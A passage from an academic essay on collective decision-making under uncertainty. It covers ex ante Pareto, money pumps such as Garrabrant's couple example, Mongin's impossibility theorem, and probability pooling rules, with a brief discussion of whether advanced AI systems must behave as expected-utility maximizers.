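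The economist Roger Myerson had already proved, in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems* (1981), that a rule for choosing among possible distributions of utility must be utilitarian if it satisfies Pareto optimality and a linearity condition. Roughly, linearity requires that if we average two sets of options, the rule's choice from the averaged set is the average of its choices from the original sets. The square-root rule violates this condition in Case Two. It picks 1.05 for each member if the group applies it to plans before the toss, but if the group waits, its choices average only 1 for each member.

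### How much does a loss in expectation matter?

However the coin lands, equal shares leave one person better off than the split would. On heads, Alice is 0.6 worse off than under the split and Bob is 0.5 better off. So after the toss, they never both have reason to complain about the result. The only complaint they share is that, before the toss, each could expect to do better under the split.

One might object that those expectations are out of date by the time the group chooses. Gustafsson agrees that the group should ignore them then. But he thinks they matter before the toss, when following a rule that will lower everyone's expectation is already a problem. If Alice and Bob could choose the group's rule before the toss, they would both do better with Harsanyi's equally weighted sum, which picks the split both times because 2.1 is more than 2.

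Someone who cares about equal results might reasonably defend the group's choices by saying that it is worth giving up 0.05 each to ensure that no one is left with only 0.5. A group that cares only about expectations can't use this defence. The last plan in the table gives Alice and Bob equal and higher expectations, so by the group's own standard nothing makes up for the loss. A group that applies the square root to final outcomes can use the defence. It also chooses equal shares in Case Two, but it never claimed to satisfy ex ante Pareto.

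It also matters whether the numbers measure well-being or utility. Gustafsson's principle is about expected well-being. If 1.6 and 0.5 are amounts of well-being, a cautious Alice might prefer 1 for certain to an even chance of 1.6 or 0.5, and she would then be glad that the group chooses equal shares. But if the numbers are utilities constructed from her choices between gambles, they already reflect her caution, so an expected utility of 1.05 means that she prefers the gamble. The group necessarily acts against what both its members want only if the numbers are utilities of this kind.

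The loss is harder to dismiss when the choice is repeated. Suppose the group faces Case Two 1,000 times with independent tosses, and the benefits add up. If it scores each round separately, it always chooses equal shares, and each person gets 1,000. Always choosing the split would give each person about 1,050 on average, with a more than 99% chance that both get over 1,000. A group that often makes such small decisions can therefore be almost certain that its rule will leave everyone worse off overall. If the group scored accumulated totals instead, it would soon start to accept the split, because an extra half unit matters less to someone who already has a lot.

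### Could the group have carried out the better plan?

A plan violates the sequential principle only if a better plan is feasible. Several decision theorists, including Levi, have held that a plan is feasible only if the agent can make its future self follow it. In Case Two, the group knows before the toss that it will choose equal shares, so on this view the plan of always taking the split was never feasible.

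Gustafsson answers that the only obstacle is the group's own way of choosing, which is what we are trying to assess. If this counted as an excuse, a rule could escape criticism just because the agent was sure to follow it. A committee that always overspends could say that staying within its budget was never feasible, because it knew it would overspend.

This answer works well when one lasting group makes all the choices, but it is less clear that it works when different people choose at different points. Suppose Alice decides if the coin lands heads and Bob decides if it lands tails. When Alice decides, she has no control over what Bob would have done, and by the square-root rule she is right to choose equal shares. Neither of them is responsible for the whole plan, so it is hard to fault either one's choice. But the argument still counts against the rule they share, because if both follow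 it, both expect to do worse than they would under another rule.

A second objection is that nobody can intend to do what they know they won't do. If so, the group cannot intentionally follow the plan of always taking the split, and the plan isn't feasible in Gustafsson's sense. He replies that forming such an intention may be irrational but still seems possible. This reply is more convincing for a committee than for an individual, because a committee can vote for a plan even if its members privately expect to overturn it, though it is debatable whether such a vote amounts to an intention. The objection also depends on the group knowing that it will follow the square-root rule, so Gustafsson's answer to the first objection applies here too.

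### The couple who pay to change their minds

Case Two is not a money pump, because nobody pays for anything and there is no outcome in which both members lose. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) introduces the standard money pump with an academic who prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. A dean charges him $20 for each swap to a contract he prefers. After three swaps, the academic has his first contract back and has lost $60. A group with fair-minded preferences need not swap its way back to where it started, but it can still pay for something it could have had for nothing.

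The mathematician Scott Garrabrant describes a married couple, Alice and Bob, who are deciding where to live for the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob feels more strongly, so they would move to Boston if these were the only options. But there is an 80% chance that Bob will be offered a job in California. He would like living there much more than in either city, and Alice would like it about as much as Boston. They will go to California if the offer comes, and must decide on a fallback in case it doesn't.

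Garrabrant doesn't assign utilities to the three places, but these numbers fit his description:

| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Bob | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |

Suppose the couple multiply their expected utilities and choose the option with the highest product. Multiplying gives the same ranking as adding logarithms, and the logarithm flattens like the square root, so this is another form of ex-ante prioritarianism. Suppose also that they can't toss a coin to choose a city. (They would like to, because an even chance of Atlanta or Boston has a product of 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, which is higher than either city's.)

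Before they hear about the job, the two fallbacks compare as follows:

| Fallback | Alice expects | Bob expects | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.52 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84 | 0.437 |
| Boston | 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.40 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92 | 0.368 |

They plan on Atlanta. Compared with Boston, it raises Alice's expectation by 30% and lowers Bob's by about 9%. Bob's loss is acceptable because he will probably get California.

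If the job falls through and they evaluate the two cities afresh, the product of their utilities is 1 × 0.2 = 0.20 for Atlanta and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for Boston. Atlanta would make Alice two and a half times as well off as Boston would, but it would cut Bob's utility to a third, and he no longer has the prospect of California to make up for it. So they now prefer Boston and would pay a penny to change their destination.

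They end up with California if the job comes through, and otherwise with Boston minus a penny. If they had chosen Boston as their fallback at the start, they would have had the same result without losing the penny. They are never better off than under that plan, and in the 20% of cases where the job falls through, both are slightly worse off (assuming they share their money).

This preference reversal violates independence, because both fallbacks come with the same 80% chance of California. With these utilities, the same reversal occurs whenever the chance of California is above one in twelve. They plan on Atlanta but switch to Boston if the job falls through.

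The pump is a more decisive objection than Case Two in one respect. The free plan is at least as good for both members of the couple whatever happens, so we can show that they lost something without averaging over outcomes or asking how cautious they are. In Case Two, by contrast, a supporter of equal shares can always point to the person those shares protected. The pump also doesn't depend on a disputed claim about feasibility, since the couple could have secured the free plan with their first choice.

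In other respects, Case Two is more troubling. The couple lose only a penny, and only because someone makes them an offer at the right moment. In Case Two, each person's expectation falls by almost 5% without anyone trying to exploit the group.

Garrabrant thinks the couple should refuse the offer and move to Atlanta as planned. The pump works only if they reevaluate their options from scratch when the job falls through.

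### Does foresight solve the problem?

The couple made a plan without asking whether they would stick to it. *Money-Pump Arguments* calls this naive choice and contrasts it with backward induction, in which an agent first predicts its later choices and then uses those predictions to make its earlier ones.

If the couple use backward induction, they realize that planning on Atlanta would actually give them California or, failing that, Boston minus a penny. Choosing Boston as their fallback at the start gives them the same cities without the payment, so they do that. But they then settle for a plan with a product of 0.368 instead of the one they liked best, with a product of 0.437, only because they know they would not go through with it. Alice's expectation drops from 0.52 to 0.40, and Bob gains.

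Foresight can make the couple exploitable in another way, as *Money-Pump Arguments* shows with a pump aimed at agents who violate independence. Suppose their fallback is Atlanta, and they know that if the job falls through, someone will offer to switch it to Boston for free. Before they hear about the job, a broker offers to block that switch for a penny, which they must pay whether or not they get California.

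If they refuse, they expect to accept the later switch, so refusing gives them an expected utility of 0.368. If they accept, they keep Atlanta as their fallback, which is worth almost 0.437 even after the payment. So they pay, even though they could have kept that fallback for free by refusing both offers. This time they are a penny worse off in every case, including when they get California. They would pay much more than a penny, since they would rather give up 0.05 of expected utility each than refuse.

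One might say that the couple's money bought them protection against changing their minds. Gustafsson accepts that paying is reasonable given their preferences, but says that the argument is directed at the preferences themselves. An expected-utility maximizer with fixed preferences wouldn't need the protection. He doesn't accept the difficulty of refusing both offers as an excuse, because the couple's preferences create that difficulty. His reply to the feasibility objection in Case Two has the same form and a similar weakness, since it assumes that the couple before the news and the couple after it are one agent with one set of preferences to criticize.

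Foresight makes no difference in Case Two, because the group makes its only choice after the coin has landed. It can predict that it will choose equal shares, but it has no earlier choice in which to use that prediction. Naive choice and backward induction therefore give the same result. If we added an offer before the toss, foresight would again lead the group to accept a loss, because it would give up almost 0.05 from each member to guarantee the split.

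### Ought to avoid losses, or will avoid them?

These arguments can support the conclusion that a group ought not to have preferences that lead it into such losses, or the prediction that capable agents, including advanced AI systems, won't have such preferences. *Money-Pump Arguments* defends only the first kind of conclusion, about what rationality requires. Some writers on AI safety have made the prediction, and inferred that sufficiently advanced systems will behave like expected-utility maximizers.

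The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that this inference often relies on "coherence theorems" that don't exist. Such a theorem would state that any agent that cannot be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect that the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley examines the theorems that people usually cite and finds that none of them is of this kind.

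For example, the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem doesn't imply that anything bad happens to an agent that violates its axioms. Neither does Savage's theorem, which derives probabilities as well as utilities from preferences. Dutch book arguments do involve guaranteed losses from a set of bets, but they concern an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem involves dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent has complete and transitive preferences.

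Money-pump arguments connect violations of the axioms with losses, but Thornley points out that they are not theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions that might be false. The pump with the broker, for example, assumes that the couple look ahead, that they will pay at least some small amount for anything they prefer, and that their choices satisfy separability, which McClennen rejects. Gustafsson's arguments for the stronger versions of independence also assume that the agent can rank every pair of options, and Thornley thinks that Gustafsson's separate money pump for that assumption fails. For continuity, *Money-Pump Arguments* gives only an argument that is almost a money pump.

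Theorems have assumptions too, as a critic could point out, and we can turn a money-pump argument into a theorem by writing its assumptions into the statement. The theorem would be that an agent that meets all those conditions and violates independence can lose money. To use it for the prediction, we would still need evidence that a particular AI system or committee meets the conditions.

An agent that can be exploited might still keep its preferences. Company boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles like the academic's, and many boards survive in competitive markets. An exploiter has to know an agent's preferences and be able to make the right offers at the right times. If this rarely happens, developers may do better to work on other weaknesses, such as poor forecasting or gullibility. A fair-minded group also has a reason not to become an expected-utility maximizer,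 since it would have to give up the concern for equal chances that led it to choose its rule.

The loss in Case Two doesn't require an exploiter, so it can occur even if exploiters are rare. It is also easy to miss. Someone who inspected the group's decisions one at a time would see it treat Alice and Bob equally each time. To notice that both were losing, they would have to compare the long-run averages with those under another rule. So whether a capable system would avoid such losses depends partly on whether its developers, or the system itself, make that comparison. Alice and Bob can object to the rule either way, because it makes them both worse off in expectation even if nobody notices.

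## What changes when members hold different beliefs

If Alice and Bob agree about the probabilities, a group that gives up its concern for equal chances can keep its plans and respect ex ante Pareto by maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities. But when they disagree about the probabilities, even a group with no interest in fairness can't both maximize expected utility and always follow its members' unanimous preferences.

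### A bet on an estate

Suppose Alice and Bob inherit an estate together. The whole estate is worth 1 to either of them, and a share is worth its proportion of the whole. They can split it equally or bet it on an event E, such as the coming winter being warmer than average. If they bet, a lawyer takes 10% of the estate for arranging it, and the remaining 90% goes to Alice if E occurs and to Bob if it doesn't. Alice gives E a probability of 0.9, and Bob gives it 0.1.

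Alice expects 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 from the bet. Bob is just as confident that he will win, so he also expects 0.81. Each expects only 0.5 from halving the estate, so ex ante Pareto requires the group to bet.

Now suppose the group maximizes expected utility with equal weights, and let q be its own probability for E. It values the bet at

q × 0.9 + (1 − q) × 0.9 = 0.9,

and the equal split at 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. It prefers the split whatever q is, because the bet wastes a tenth of the estate however the winter turns out. Mongin (2016) calls this kind of agreement spurious unanimity, since Alice and Bob both want the bet only because they disagree about E, and it is debatable whether such agreement should bind a group.

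Unequal weights can solve this case. If Alice's utility counts for 2/3 and Bob's for 1/3, and the group adopts Alice's probability of 0.9, it values the bet at 0.57 and the split at 0.5. But suppose the group then faces a decision that affects only Bob. He can have a quarter of the estate for certain, or half of it if E doesn't occur and nothing if it does. Bob expects 0.45 from the gamble, so he prefers it. The group expects him to get only 0.05 from it, so it overrules him even though Alice is indifferent.

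### Mongin's impossibility theorem

The economist Philippe Mongin proved that no choice of weights and probabilities avoids every such conflict. In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (Mongin, 1995), the members and the group all satisfy Savage's axioms, so each of them maximizes expected utility with their own probabilities. Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* gives the result for two members in its sharpest form. It assumes that their probabilities differ and that we can't turn one member's utility function into the other's by changing its zero and unit, or by also reversing its sign. What follows depends on how much the Pareto principle demands:

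- If the group only has to be indifferent when both members are, it must copy one member's probabilities and either copy that member's utilities or exactly reverse them.
- If the group has to prefer whatever both members strictly prefer, it must copy one member's probabilities and utilities.
- If the group also has to side with a member who has a preference when the other is indifferent, no group preference meets the conditions. Even a dictatorship fails, because it ignores Bob when Alice is indifferent.

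The indifference clause makes the group's value for a prospect a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, but each member now computes that expectation with their own probabilities. Consider a prospect that gives Bob 1 if E occurs and 0 otherwise, and doesn't affect Alice. Bob finds it as good as 0.1 for certain, and Alice is indifferent, so the group must find the two equally good. If Bob's utility has any weight, the group's probability for E must be 0.1. By the same reasoning, a prospect that affects only Alice shows that the probability must be 0.9 if her utility has any weight. The group has only one probability for E, so it has to give one of them a weight of zero, which violates the last version of the Pareto principle.

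The exceptions follow from the same reasoning. If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, the two requirements are compatible and Harsanyi's theorem applies. If they have the same utilities, no prospect affects only one of them, and the group can use a weighted average of their probabilities.

A group with more than two members can sometimes satisfy every condition even when both beliefs and utilities differ. Suppose Carol has Alice's utilities and Bob's beliefs, while Dan has Bob's utilities and Alice's beliefs. If all four have equal weight, the sum of their expected utilities is also the expected utility of a group that gives E a probability of 0.5 and adds Alice's utility to Bob's. This group satisfies even the strongest Pareto condition. The bet on the estate no longer causes trouble because Carol expects only 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 from it and votes against it. So the impossibility depends on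 a correlation between what people want and what they believe. Such correlations are common, since people who disagree about the facts often have different interests.

Another exception allows the group to value the same outcome differently in different circumstances. It can then rank prospects by adding up the members' own expectations, which gives the bet 1.62 and the split 1. In effect, Alice's utility counts nine times as much as Bob's if E occurs, and Bob's counts nine times as much as hers if it doesn't. But we can no longer tell what the group believes. Its choices fit a probability of 0.5 for E with those weights, but they fit 0.9 just as well if we rescale the utilities to compensate. Mongin considers this unacceptable for anyone who wants the group to have beliefs at all. When he adds enough structure to identify the group's probabilities, the impossibility returns for any set of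 circumstances in which the members' tastes are diverse enough.

### Other theories of choice run into the same problem

The problem with the estate remains if agents consider a range of probabilities instead of maximizing expected utility with a single one. Many people are reluctant to settle on one probability for an unfamiliar event, and economists have developed theories that allow for this. Suppose a cautious group with equal weights considers every probability for E from 0.1 to 0.9 and judges each option by the probability least favourable to it. The group would still value the bet at 0.9 and the split at 1, because the split has the larger total whether or not E occurs.

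Zuber (2015), in *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle*, proves a general result of this kind. He assumes that every agent's ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, and that it satisfies independence for lotteries with known probabilities. The ranking must also satisfy monotonicity, which means that if one prospect is at least as good as another in every circumstance, the agent ranks it at least as high, and strictly higher if it is better in some circumstance. Many well-known theories of choice under uncertainty satisfy these conditions, including the cautious rule just described. Zuber also assumes that the members' tastes are diverse, meaning that for each member there are two lotteries between which only that member has a preference.

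Under these assumptions, the group can belong to the same class and obey the strong Pareto principle only if all its members maximize expected utility and have the same beliefs. The group then maximizes a weighted sum of their expected utilities. More flexible theories therefore make the problem worse in one respect, because members who depart from expected utility can't form a consistent group even if they all consider the same range of probabilities.

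Zuber's theorem doesn't cover the square-root rule for expectations, which violates independence even when everyone knows the probabilities. If the group applies the rule to each member's own expectation, it scores the bet at √0.81 + √0.81 = 1.8 and the split at √0.5 + √0.5, or about 1.41, so it takes the bet, as ex ante Pareto requires. But this choice violates monotonicity, because whoever wins, the result scores √0.9, or about 0.95, which is less than the split's score.

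Zuber mentions dropping monotonicity as a possible way out, but warns that the group then has to deal with inconsistency over time. In the estate example, suppose the group takes the bet, the lawyer collects her 10%, and the winter turns out warm. Giving Alice everything that remains scores 0.95, while halving it scores 2 × √0.45, or about 1.34. If the group is free to reconsider, it halves what remains, and it does the same after a cold winter. Alice and Bob each end up with 0.45, although they could have had 0.5 by halving the estate at the start. Unlike in Case Two, both members are worse off whatever happens.

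### Averaging beliefs and learning from evidence

To maximize expected utility when its members disagree, a group has to give up part of ex ante Pareto. In 2004, Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed keeping the principle only for prospects that depend on events to which all members give the same probability. The group would then have to follow its members on a bet about a fair coin, but not on the bet about the winter. Mongin and Pivato report that, under Savage's axioms, this restricted principle makes the group's utility a weighted sum of the members' utilities and its probabilities a weighted average of theirs (linear pooling).

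Linear pooling causes problems when the group learns something. Suppose Alice thinks the probability of heavy rain this week is 0.8, and the probability that the local river will flood if it does rain heavily is 0.9. Bob gives 0.2 and 0.1 for the same two probabilities. The table shows the probabilities they assign to the three possible cases, with the equal-weight average and a geometric alternative.

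| | Alice | Bob | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain and a flood | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.1875 |
| Heavy rain, no flood | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.1875 |
| No heavy rain | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.625 |

Suppose it rains heavily. If the group updates the average it formed earlier, its probability for a flood becomes 0.37 / 0.50 = 0.74. If it instead averages Alice's and Bob's new opinions, it gets ½ × (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.5. The results differ because Alice thought rain four times as likely as Bob did, so updating the earlier average gives her view of what happens after rain four times the weight of his. One might welcome this, since Alice predicted the rain better than Bob did. Averaging their new opinions gives them equal weight regardless of how well they predicted the rain.

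A group that averages its members' current beliefs each time it makes a decision can lose money. Before any rain, a bookmaker offers a ticket for 0.70 that pays 1 if there is a flood, with a refund if it doesn't rain heavily. The group buys it because it thinks the probability of a flood is 0.74 if it rains heavily. If it does, the group averages again, values the ticket at 0.5, and sells it back for 0.55, losing 0.15. If it doesn't, the group only gets its money back. The group could avoid this by averaging once and then updating its own probabilities, but its beliefs would then no longer be an equal average of what Alice and Bob now think, and they would depend on the date of the first average.

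Geometric pooling avoids the discrepancy. For each case, the group multiplies Alice's probability by Bob's and takes the square root, then rescales the results to add up to 1. (With unequal weights, it raises each probability to the power of that member's weight.) The table gives equal probabilities to a flood and no flood after heavy rain, so the updated probability of a flood is 0.5. Pooling the new opinions also gives 0.5, because √(0.9 × 0.1) equals √(0.1 × 0.9). The two results match in general because learning that it has rained removes some cases and multiplies each member's remaining probabilities by a constant, which cancels when the group rescales.

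### Dietrich's linear-geometric rule

Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, asks which groups can maximize expected utility and also respond to evidence as a rational individual would. His main axiom, dynamic rationality, says that when all members learn the same thing, the group preferences formed from their updated preferences must match those the group would get by updating its own. A group that satisfies this axiom can consult its members again at every stage without overturning its plans, as long as the members' utilities stay the same and they update on shared evidence.

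Dietrich combines this axiom with a Pareto condition even weaker than the restricted one, because people can agree about one event as a result of disagreeing about others. Suppose a will is missing. Initially, the probability is 3/8 that it is in the desk, 3/8 that it is in the attic, and 1/4 that it is at the bank. Alice then searches the desk and Bob searches the attic, and neither finds it. Alice now gives the attic 0.6 and Bob gives the desk 0.6, so both think there is a 60% chance that the will is in the house. Under the restricted principle, the group must bet on the house if both want to. But if they shared what they knew, they would know that the will is at the bank. Pivato and Tchouante (2024) discuss such cases under the name "complementary ignorance" in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*.

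Dietrich's minimal Pareto condition requires the group to be indifferent between two prospects if all its members are indifferent between them and agree on the probability of every event. He adds a continuity condition, under which the group's preferences don't jump when its members' preferences change gradually. He proves that, with at least three possible states of the world and fixed utilities, a group satisfies all these conditions if and only if it adds utilities linearly and pools probabilities geometrically. When there are only two states, linear pooling of probabilities also satisfies them. If utilities can vary, the weights may depend on them but not on the members' beliefs.

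The choice of pooling rule can change what a group does. In Dietrich's example, two gentlemen must decide whether to fight a duel. Both value winning at 1 and not fighting at 0, but the first values losing at −5 and the second at 0. Each gives himself an 85% chance of winning, the second mainly because he might have the better weapon. Both want to fight, but with equal weights the group rejects the duel under both linear and geometric pooling. They then learn that the second does not have a better weapon. With linear pooling, if the group updates its earlier average, the duel has an expected value of 0.08 and the group approves it. If the group instead averages the men's new opinions, the value is −0.19 and it rejects the duel. With geometric pooling, the value is about 0.01 by either method, so the group narrowly approves the duel.

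Dietrich's rule gives up quite a lot to achieve this. It pools Alice's 0.9 and Bob's 0.1 for the warm winter to 0.5, and the group still rejects the bet on the estate, against both their wishes. The group can overrule its members even when they want exactly the same thing. Suppose two tickets offer the same prize, which Alice and Bob would share. The first wins if there is heavy rain without a flood, and the second has a 22.5% chance of winning otherwise. By the probabilities in the table, Alice puts the tickets' chances of winning at 0.08 and 0.207, and Bob puts them at 0.18 and 0.1845, so both prefer the second. With geometric pooling, the group's chances are 0.1875 and about 0.183, so it chooses the first. A group that used the linear average would agree with its members.

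Geometric pooling also depends on how finely the group divides up the possibilities. In the table, the group's total probability of heavy rain is 0.375. If the group had never distinguished between heavy rain with and without a flood, it would have pooled its members' probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 into 0.5. Linear pooling gives 0.5 either way. Dietrich replies that people often revise their own probabilities when they start to consider finer distinctions, so linear pooling isn't stable in practice either. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the group's probability should change when its members' probabilities stay the same.

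A single member can also veto a possibility by giving it zero probability, since the product is then zero. This is useful when Alice has learned that something is false, because the group learns it from her at once, but dangerous when she is merely overconfident.

Dietrich conjectures that a group that keeps the restricted Pareto principle and is also dynamically rational must take all its beliefs from one member. Even his weaker conditions make the group add its members' utilities, so the group still can't prefer Diamond's coin toss to both outright gifts.

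### Events on which members nearly agree

Linear and geometric pooling both determine the group's beliefs by the same kind of theorem that determines how it weighs people's interests. Pivato and Tchouante object that forming beliefs is a problem about evidence, while weighing interests is an ethical one. They look for a Pareto principle that determines how to weigh interests but lets the group form its beliefs in whatever way suits the evidence.

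Pivato and Tchouante use events on which people with very different opinions nearly agree. They call this almost-objective uncertainty. Suppose Alice expects a warm winter and Bob a cold one, but neither has any view about the sixth decimal place of the average temperature. If each spreads probability smoothly over the possible temperatures, both will think the chance that this digit is even is close to ½. The agreement is closer for later digits. The mathematician Henri Poincaré used the same idea to explain why people agree about the odds of a roulette wheel whose exact motion nobody knows.

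Their axiom concerns sequences of prospects that depend on later and later digits, or on similar events. If every member eventually prefers one sequence to another by a margin that doesn't shrink to zero, the group must not eventually prefer the second to the first in the same way. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, a group satisfies the axiom if and only if its utility for outcomes is a weighted sum of its members' utilities, with no negative weights. In effect, the distant digits provide lotteries that people with different beliefs can share, and Harsanyi's argument works for those lotteries. The theorem doesn't constrain the group's beliefs about the winter.

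The axiom also does not apply to the bet on the estate. If Alice and Bob bet on a distant digit instead, each would expect only about 0.45, and both would rather halve the estate, as would the group.

Unlike Mongin's conditions, this axiom is compatible with members who have different beliefs and attitudes to uncertainty. But it achieves this by excluding almost every choice that people actually disagree about, and it strictly applies only in the limit. It also doesn't help a group that cares about equal chances, because the theorem assumes that the group's value for a prospect lies between the lowest and highest expected utilities the group considers possible. So when the group is practically certain of the probabilities, it cannot value a coin toss above both of its outcomes.

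Pivato and Tchouante propose a separate axiom for beliefs. It covers prospects with only two possible outcomes, where everyone agrees which outcome is better, as with the two tickets. If all members think one such prospect is at least as good as another, the group must agree. For expected-utility maximizers, this makes the group's probabilities a weighted average of its members' probabilities. The group faces the earlier problem because the weights generally can't stay fixed when everyone updates on new information, and geometric pooling can violate the axiom.

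More recently, *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) applies a similar idea to members who are unsure of their own probabilities and regard several as plausible. Earlier work by Eric Danan and colleagues had restricted Pareto to choices in which the members share the same tastes. They found that this limits the probabilities the group may use, since each must be a weighted average of probabilities that the members find plausible, one from each member. Kurata and Nakamura study a counterpart of that principle and find that it prevents the group from considering too few probabilities, since every combination of the members' plausible probabilities must contribute to some probability that the group uses.

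Kurata and Nakamura also restrict their principle to shared tastes. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) explains that the unrestricted version has the same problem as ordinary Pareto and gives no positive result. The restriction excludes the bet on the estate, because Alice and Bob want opposite outcomes.

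## Judging outcomes instead of members' expectations

The pooling rules in the previous section are meant to preserve only part of ex ante Pareto. A simpler response is to drop the principle entirely. The group then uses its own probabilities to maximize the expected value of a utility function for final outcomes, and unanimity binds it only when every member is better off in one outcome than in another. Such a group satisfies Hammond's axioms for decision trees, so it keeps to its plans. It can also prefer equal outcomes to unequal ones, but it will sometimes refuse a prospect that all its members want.

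### Hammond's route to ex post optimality

Hammond defended this approach in a 1983 chapter, *Ex-Post Optimality as a Dynamically Consistent Objective for Collective Choice Under Uncertainty*. His early work on the subject also includes *Utilitarianism, uncertainty and information* (1982). He told Mongin in *Interview of Peter J. Hammond* (2019) that he had started from a problem for egalitarian economists like himself. When people disagree about probabilities, an allocation that is equal and efficient in expectation will rarely lead to equal results.

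Even without the lawyer's fee, the bet on the estate shows the difficulty. Alice and Bob each expect 0.9, and neither can expect more unless the other expects less. But after the winter, one of them has everything, and an egalitarian group will again want to break its plan and divide the estate.

In 1980, Hammond realized that an argument he had made about choices without risk also worked for decision trees with chance events, where it implied independence. He rewrote his paper to argue that dynamic consistency requires the ex post approach, which judges final outcomes. For example, if the group adds the square roots of members' final shares, it scores halving the estate at 1.41 and sole ownership at 1, both before and after the winter. It therefore never wants the bet and has no plan that it would later break.

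This argument is no reason to prefer the ex post approach to Harsanyi's weighted sum when everyone agrees about the probabilities, because the sum is dynamically consistent too. The argument applies to groups that care about equal results or whose members have different beliefs.

The group can still take its members' views into account. Hammond suggested to Mongin that it could adopt their attitudes to risk, if it found these ethically appropriate, and could combine their probabilities directly. He had recommended geometric pooling in a letter around 1970. When Mongin asked whether he still endorsed his ex post solution, Hammond didn't withdraw it, but said his interest in the subject had been essentially passive for at least 25 years after those papers.

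He also suggested that the consequences for each person could include some measure of equity, if equity is good for individuals. The group could then keep a plain sum of utilities, but Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, quote Hammond's warning that the redefined value "may bear little relation to individual preferences". In *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty*, Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2015) complain that Hammond and Broome don't explain how their utilities would give priority to the worst off, or how far the group would depart from its members' preferences. Overruling a unanimous group requires both a reason and a rule for when to do it.

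### Agreement for opposite reasons

One reason is that people can agree about what to do while disagreeing about both its likely effects and the value of those effects. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, imagines a poor country with old traditions of farming and handicraft. An international organization offers to pay for a bridge to a richer, fast-growing neighbour. Some of the inhabitants want the bridge because they expect it to bring in many new products, people and techniques, which will end a way of life they consider backward. The others value that way of life, but they want the bridge too, because they think their country is too small to interest the neighbour's businesses and expect only a little extra convenience.

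Suppose the traditionalists value a flood at −10, extra convenience at 3 and no bridge at 0. They think a flood has a probability of 0.1, so they expect 0.1 × (−10) + 0.9 × 3 = 1.7 from the bridge. If they shared the modernizers' belief that the probability is 0.9, they would expect −8.7 and oppose it. They support the bridge only if they think the probability of a flood is below 3/13, or about 23%.

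Mongin argues that the organization should not treat this unanimity as a case for building the bridge. A planner needs reasons for a decision, and a bare preference is not a reason, since it may express only a taste. If I prefer reading to exercise, it doesn't follow that I ought to read more or that society should spend more on libraries. So the planner must look at people's reasons for their preferences. Here those reasons conflict, and the Pareto principle gives no way to decide between them. The planner has no case against the bridge either, unless it forms its own view of the probabilities and weighs the two groups' interests, as a group that follows the ex post approach does.

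This argument has the advantage of not assuming that the planner maximizes expected utility. A defender of Pareto could answer Mongin's impossibility theorem by giving up expected utility, but the bridge gives us a separate reason to doubt Pareto.

The argument less clearly permits a committee to ignore its members' instructions. Mongin distinguishes the Pareto principle, which concerns preferences, from democratic sovereignty, which concerns decisions. A unanimous vote can make a decision legitimate even if people voted for different reasons. If the inhabitants have authority over the bridge and vote to build it, an official who answers to them may have to build it, even though their preferences alone would not bind an outside planner.

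A natural repair is to require the group to follow its members only when they agree about both probabilities and utilities. Mongin finds that this avoids his impossibility theorem, but he still rejects it because of another example. An urn contains black and white balls, and 10% of them are white. Alice and Bob each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. Both happen to draw a white one. Alice thinks Bob probably drew a black ball, so she gives a probability of 0.9 to an odd number of white draws, and Bob reasons in the same way. If the group could bet on odd or even for a prize they would share, both would want to bet on odd. But an observer who knows the set-up and hears both opinions can work out that each of them saw a white ball. The total is two, so the group should bet on even.

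Alice and Bob want the same thing and agree about the probability, so their unanimity isn't spurious. As with the missing will, each lacks something the other knows, and they would correct the mistake if they told each other their opinions. The example therefore gives the group a reason to share information before it acts, but not to overrule members who have already shared theirs.

### Prospects with no better result

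The arguments from the bridge and the urn don't apply to Diamond's coin, because Alice and Bob know the same things and agree about the odds. The objection to preferring the coin is that this preference violates dominance. Fleurbaey's dominance is slightly weaker than Zuber's monotonicity, because it requires the group to rank a prospect strictly higher only if its result is better in every state.

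A committee that applies the square-root rule to expectations prefers the toss to either outright gift, even though it ranks neither result of the toss above either gift. Suppose the good is worth 1 if the committee hands it over now, but only x if the committee spends time and money on a toss. The gift scores 1 and the toss scores 2 × √(x/2). The toss scores higher whenever x is above ½, so the committee would give up almost half the good's value to hold it. Whoever won, the committee would rank the result below the gift it turned down.

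Fleurbaey explains why dominance is compelling by imagining an adviser who shares the group's ranking of final outcomes and already knows how the coin will land. If the adviser could recommend a choice, the group should obviously listen. When one prospect is worse than another in every state, the group knows without asking that the adviser would recommend the other. It would be strange to ignore that recommendation just because the adviser is absent.

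Diamond could use Broome's reply and count losing a fair toss as a better outcome than being passed over. Fleurbaey accepts this way of describing outcomes, and under it the preference for the toss satisfies dominance. So dominance only rules out the committee's ranking the two final outcomes equally while also saying that how they came about makes a difference. It doesn't show that the committee was wrong to want the toss.

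### What a fully informed member would want

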